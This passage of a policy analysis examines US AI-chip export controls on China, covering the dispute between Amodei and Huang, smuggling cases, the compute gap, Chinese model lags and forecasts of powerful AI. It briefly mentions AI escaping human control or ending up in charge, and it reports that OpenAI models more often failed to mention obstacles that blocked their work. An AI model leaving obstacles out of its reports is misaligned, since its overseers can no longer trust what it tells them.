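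A large lead could also provoke the conflict it was meant to prevent. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI. Chip controls may add to this danger, because China loses less by interrupting production of Taiwan's advanced chips if it cannot buy them.

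Chhabra defends a large lead on the grounds that China is already preparing to fight the United States. He wants to return to the approach of the Cold War, when Western governments aimed to do more than keep the Soviet Union two generations behind in technology. But a government preparing for a possible war still has to choose whether and when to start it, and the belief that its position is about to become hopeless might affect that choice.

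Amodei warns that powerful systems could escape human control, but Bauschard objects that he treats them as obedient tools of governments when he writes about China. Tegmark makes the same objection to the entente strategy, which he thinks ends with machines in charge whichever country builds them first. Amodei answers that a lead gives time for caution, but this answer holds only if American companies use that time to work on safety.

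Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about export controls but does not think "an aggressively adversarial framing" will lead to good outcomes. He also faults Amodei for committing Anthropic to the race on the grounds that others will go ahead anyway. His support for controls is compatible with his objection to the framing, because Washington can refuse to sell chips to China without describing it as an enemy. If AI is a threat to both countries, they will eventually need to discuss it.

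### Beijing's reply and the charge of self-interest

China responded within two days to Amodei's September 2026 essay. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The Commerce Ministry took the essay as more evidence that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", as Stan reported, although Amodei does not speak for the U.S. government and has fought with it.

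Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told *Global Times* that Amodei contradicted himself by asking China to cooperate while trying to slow it down. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, described how this looks from Beijing. If Washington wants help with safety while restricting China's access to compute, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

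Restricting China's access to chips and seeking its help in pacing AI development are compatible in principle. The United States and the Soviet Union signed limits on nuclear weapons in 1972 while Western governments were still restricting technology exports to the Soviet bloc. But those limits left the two sides roughly balanced, whereas Amodei wants China to cooperate while it is behind and Washington is working to widen the gap. Because he would keep the controls in place, Washington could not offer to relax them in return.

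Other Chinese commentators suggested a commercial motive. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Anthropic faced growing competition from cheap Chinese open-source models and wanted to protect its advantage. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, argued that a company gains in valuation and political importance when people regard its product as decisive for national security. In June, Yao Xu and Guo Borui had made the argument more carefully in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), writing that safety and commercial aims can reinforce each other, for example because mandatory testing would cost Anthropic little and smaller developers much more.

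In May 2025, after Anthropic endorsed the Diffusion Rule, an Nvidia spokesperson said that "America cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI" (McKay, *NVIDIA and Anthropic Clash Over AI Chip Export Controls*). The next month, Huang said that Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it" (Nusca, 2025). Anthropic accused Huang of putting words in Amodei's mouth, and Amodei called Huang's account of his motives an "outrageous lie" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). On Patel's podcast in 2026, Huang complained that the United States was conceding the Chinese market "all for the benefit of one company".

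Anthropic stands to gain from the controls. They weaken its Chinese competitors, and chips that Nvidia cannot send to China are available to American buyers. Anthropic also went public in November 2026, so its shareholders benefit if investors believe that powerful AI is close and that few companies can build it. But Anthropic gives up revenue by refusing Chinese customers. Yao and Guo also point out that Anthropic's closeness to national security policy did not protect it in June, when the Commerce Department's restrictions on two of its models led it to withdraw them worldwide.

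Nvidia has an obvious interest in opposing export controls because it wants to sell chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren told the December hearing that Huang had "spent years boosting the profits of his company" at the expense of national security (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Schneider argues that only Nvidia and AMD profit from exporting AI chips to China, and suspects that other American technology companies keep quiet because they fear Nvidia will put them at the back of the queue for chips. Huang denies that Nvidia does this.

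In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of Microsoft computing capacity that runs on Nvidia chips. Yet Anthropic is the most important customer for competing chips. Huang attributes all the growth of Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium to Anthropic, according to Big Technology. Nvidia therefore profits when Anthropic grows, but less if Anthropic uses other companies' chips to do so.

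Self-interest on either side doesn't settle whether the controls work. Huang would want to sell to China whether or not sales slowed Huawei down, and Anthropic would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors whether powerful AI arrived in 2027 or 2040. Since both have something to gain, pointing out their motives doesn't help Washington decide what to sell. Self-interest is a better reason to distrust claims that only the interested party can check. Huang told Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips but gave no exact number, and Amodei did not give the exact training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

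## The disputed facts: smuggling, the compute gap and the forecast date

### Smuggling

In its April 2025 comment on the Diffusion Rule, Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed graphics chips "alongside live lobsters". Nvidia accused the company of telling "tall tales" (Nolan, 2025), and a spokesperson mocked the idea that anyone could move "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" that way.

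Both incidents happened, and TechSpot pointed out that photographs of the seized goods exist, but neither involved AI chips. In *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip debate*, Combs checked the articles that Anthropic had cited. The false belly hid nine mobile phones and 202 Intel processors made for ordinary computers. The lobsters were packed in a box with 70 graphics cards. Anthropic also described a "major smuggling operation" in which a South Korean company sent 53,000 banned American chips to China between 2020 and 2023. Those chips were worth $12 million, or about $226 each, roughly a hundredth of the price of an H100.

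Nvidia was right that AI servers are too big to hide under clothing. The smuggling cases that matter for AI involve freight companies and false paperwork.

In March 2025, Singapore prosecutors told a court that a fraud case against three men involved $390 million of transactions in American servers that had gone on to Malaysia. Anthropic wrote that prosecutors had alleged a scheme to supply DeepSeek. But according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025), the link to DeepSeek came from the Singapore media.

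By July 2026 four companies also faced charges in the case (Chua, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026). Prosecutors say three of the accused lied to Dell, Super Micro and Asus about who would use the servers. In November prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person, a company director, over 917 servers (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips fraud*, 2026). At eight chips per server, a common design, that would be about 7,300 chips. Convictions would not by themselves establish that the chips reached China, because the alleged crime is lying to suppliers.

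The American case against three people linked to Super Micro, a Californian server maker, is larger and more specific. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors allege that a front company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that a shipping company repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. To fool inspectors, the conspirators allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas and used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto them.

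One of the three, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Super Micro itself is not a defendant. In August, Taiwan indicted nine people over illegal server exports, reportedly including a senior manager at Nvidia, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

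Amodei had argued that smugglers could hide a $1 billion trade but would struggle to hide a $10 billion one. The Super Micro case partly supports him, since the front company's purchases came to $2.5 billion and investigators did find out. But prosecutors say that at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At that pace, a year's shipments would total about $9 billion. The charges came ten months later, too late to stop the alleged shipments.

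His broader claim, that smuggling cannot supply millions of chips, is better supported. At $23,500 each, $2.5 billion buys at most about 106,000 H100s, and fewer if the price includes the rest of the server. China would need about ten schemes of that size to get a million.

Chinese companies could also get around the controls legally, by renting chips abroad. Anthropic's *2028* cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Until the rule of November 2026, export law covered the sale of a chip but not its rental, so the two companies had no need for secrecy. Amodei's argument about the size of a secret trade therefore doesn't apply to these rentals.

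Huawei also got around the controls by going directly to a manufacturer. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, for Huawei's Ascend chips in 2023 and 2024. Huawei's 910C uses two dies, so if Huawei could find enough memory, it could make almost 1.5 million chips, each about 60 per cent as good as an H100 in practice. That is far more chips than any known smuggling ring has moved.

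### The compute gap

China therefore has millions of chips, but processing power is the more useful comparison. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Most of Nvidia's are far more powerful. Huawei's output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to about 23 million, so Huawei makes just under 4 per cent as much processing power.

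Anthropic's *2028* gives the same 4 per cent for 2026, and 2 per cent for 2027. Both figures come from McGuire, who assumed that Huawei would make twice as many chips as the high end of public estimates. In his middle case, Huawei's share is under 3 per cent, falling to 1 per cent by 2027. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts Huawei at 1 to 2 per cent of American output in 2026, according to the Hudson Institute.

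Nvidia disagrees about what this means. A spokesperson told The Wire China that China's ability to "yield and scale competitive AI systems" was a fact, and pointed to leading Chinese models that run well on Chinese hardware. The models may run well on that hardware, but that doesn't increase total output.

Epoch AI traces the shortage mainly to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the computing dies. Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign memory, and with Chinese memory alone its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. After 2028, the weakness of the chips matters more. Huawei's manufacturer cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it fits only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of usable memory in 2028, Epoch AI expects it to reach only 11 per cent of Nvidia's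 output.

These figures are good evidence for the controls on chipmaking equipment and memory, which directly limit Huawei. They are weaker evidence for the ban on selling finished chips, because they leave out everything China imports, smuggles or rents. McGuire calculated that three million H200s, sold in one year, would give China more computing power than its own factories could make in any year before 2028 or 2029. Nvidia's licensed sales in its third quarter of 2026 were at most a thirtieth of that number.

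Anthropic's evidence that the controls slowed Chinese training is also weaker than it looks. Its April 2025 comment cites Epoch AI's finding that, since late 2021, American laboratories had increased their training compute about fivefold a year and Chinese ones only threefold. At those rates, the gap widens by two thirds every year. But the first controls came in October 2022, so something else must have started the slowdown, though the controls may have prolonged it.

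### Why Chinese models are so close

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than these chip figures suggest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a proprietary model first reaching a given score and the release of the weights of a model that matches it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Counted to 3 December instead, the lag is 93 days.

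Most other estimates are longer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the US frontier, Digital Watch reports in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz guessed that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, was six months behind.

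How Chinese models compare with American ones also depends on the task. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports tests in which Kimi K3 beat the best American models at building web pages. But British and American government evaluators found it well below the leading models at hacking, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

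If American training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods double what each unit of compute achieves every year, effective compute grows tenfold a year. By this rough calculation, a country with a tenth of the compute and the same methods should be about a year behind. A country eight months behind would have about a fifth of the compute (10^(−8/12) ≈ 0.22), and one four months behind would have nearly half (10^(−4/12) ≈ 0.46). Faster progress in methods would shorten all these lags.

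Anthropic's paper *2028* cites an estimate that America would have 11 times China's compute if Washington tightened the export rules. By this arithmetic, China would then be just over a year behind, near the bottom of the 12-to-24-month range that Anthropic hopes for. Chinese laboratories now perform as if they had between a fifth and a half of American compute, or more.

Anthropic attributes this to evasion of export controls and to distillation, the practice of training one model on the answers of another. It says Chinese laboratories open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. Distillation saves compute because the American company has already run the experiments, including the failed ones. It might also leave a model better at familiar tests than at new work. In line with this, *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that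 open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, which developers cannot train for. Mowshowitz called Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled" and thought it probably did better on benchmarks than in practice. But a developer can also get that pattern by training hard for public tests, without copying anyone.

The other explanation is that Chinese researchers are very good. McGuire, who wants the controls to stay, thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in research talent, algorithms, data and electricity. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a passage Anthropic quotes that Chinese companies needed twice the computing power for the same results, and perhaps four times once he allowed for their less efficient use of data. His remarks predate the 2026 models, so the efficiency gap may have closed since.

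Talent is surely part of the answer, because a laboratory needs skill to make good use of rented chips or copied answers. But given Liang's account, it is hard to believe that efficiency alone offsets such a large shortage of chips. Access to foreign chips and models probably explains much of the difference, though nobody has published figures showing how much is due to access and how much to talent. If Anthropic is right about the cause, the ban on chip sales has so far gained much less time than it could have.

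The widening gap in chip output also undercuts Anthropic's April 2025 claim that the window for controls was "now—not later". If Huawei falls further behind Nvidia until 2027 and cannot catch up before 2030, as Epoch AI expects, chip controls could still work well in 2028 or 2029. One reason to act early is that chips sold today keep running for years, but the case for urgency depends mostly on how soon powerful AI arrives.

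### The 2026–27 forecast

Anthropic's most cautious forecast, that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", cannot be proved wrong before the end of 2027. The firmer version on its web page gives "late 2026 or early 2027", a period that ends in a few months. The best systems are closer to some of Anthropic's four properties of powerful AI than to others.

AI models have come closest to Nobel-level ability in mathematics. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem in the subject. That month Anthropic and OpenAI also released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the 1970s (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). Anthropic's definition requires such ability in *most* disciplines, including biology and engineering. OpenAI's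 models can now design proteins that bind to chosen targets, which is useful but not yet comparable with the mathematics. About 11 per cent of the designs worked, and specialised biology models helped.

The ability to use a computer as a person does is the easiest to accept as achieved. Claude models have been able to operate a mouse and keyboard since October 2024. Almost every model failed ARC-AGI-3 when it was released in March 2026. The test measures whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70 per cent on the standard set-up and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test.

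Models can also work alone for days. In July Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had taken 60 hours to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. It is less well established that models can work for weeks or behave like good employees. OpenAI found in two tests that its November models were more likely than their predecessor to fail to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

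There is least public evidence for AI's ability to control laboratories, robots and factories. Designing a protein is a different skill from running the equipment that tests it.

By Anthropic's definition, powerful AI had not clearly arrived by early December 2026, though the forecast looks much better than it did to sceptics in 2025. Experts polled by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May were far more doubtful about a broader milestone, AI that beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Their median forecast was 2050, but they answered before the November proofs.

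### Did it take millions of chips?

Amodei also predicted that such systems would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. The dollar figure is easier to check, but no leading company has published the cost of its latest model. According to The Next Web, OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so its adjusted costs were about $21 billion in three months. That total covers salaries and serving over a billion users as well as training.

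The number of chips is just as uncertain. McGuire estimates that in December 2025 the largest data centre in operation, xAI's Colossus, had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s. A company can train across several sites and needs more chips for experiments and customers, so a leading developer may well use a million in all, though one model may not need that many.

Kimi K3.1 Pro counts against the prediction. If Moonshot could match the best American model of two months earlier without millions of first-rate chips, then a follower needs far fewer of them than the leader. Moonshot may have done this through distillation. Either way, controls on chips alone would delay China by less than Amodei's argument implies.

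### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Amodei's hope for a durable lead depends on AI helping to build better AI. The strongest evidence for this comes from METR, an independent evaluator that had access to Anthropic's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

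Google DeepMind reported the opposite in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but the laboratory's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. By late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, was saying that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

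The companies might differ because AI seems to speed up research most where someone has already framed the problem. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 choose experiments for eight open-ended research tasks, and it used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt. But when Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent.

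Even if the speed-up is real, it does not guarantee a lasting lead, because Chinese laboratories can benefit from it too. They can use American models for their own research, as Anthropic complains, and they can download Kimi K3.1 Pro for free.

By Raschka's figures, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind American models at its release in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. If American models now improve twice as fast, 64 days of progress equals about 128 days at the old pace, so the gap in ability has hardly changed. This is a crude check based on only two releases, and American companies have stronger models that they haven't released. But among publicly available models, AI-assisted research has not yet given the United States a growing lead.
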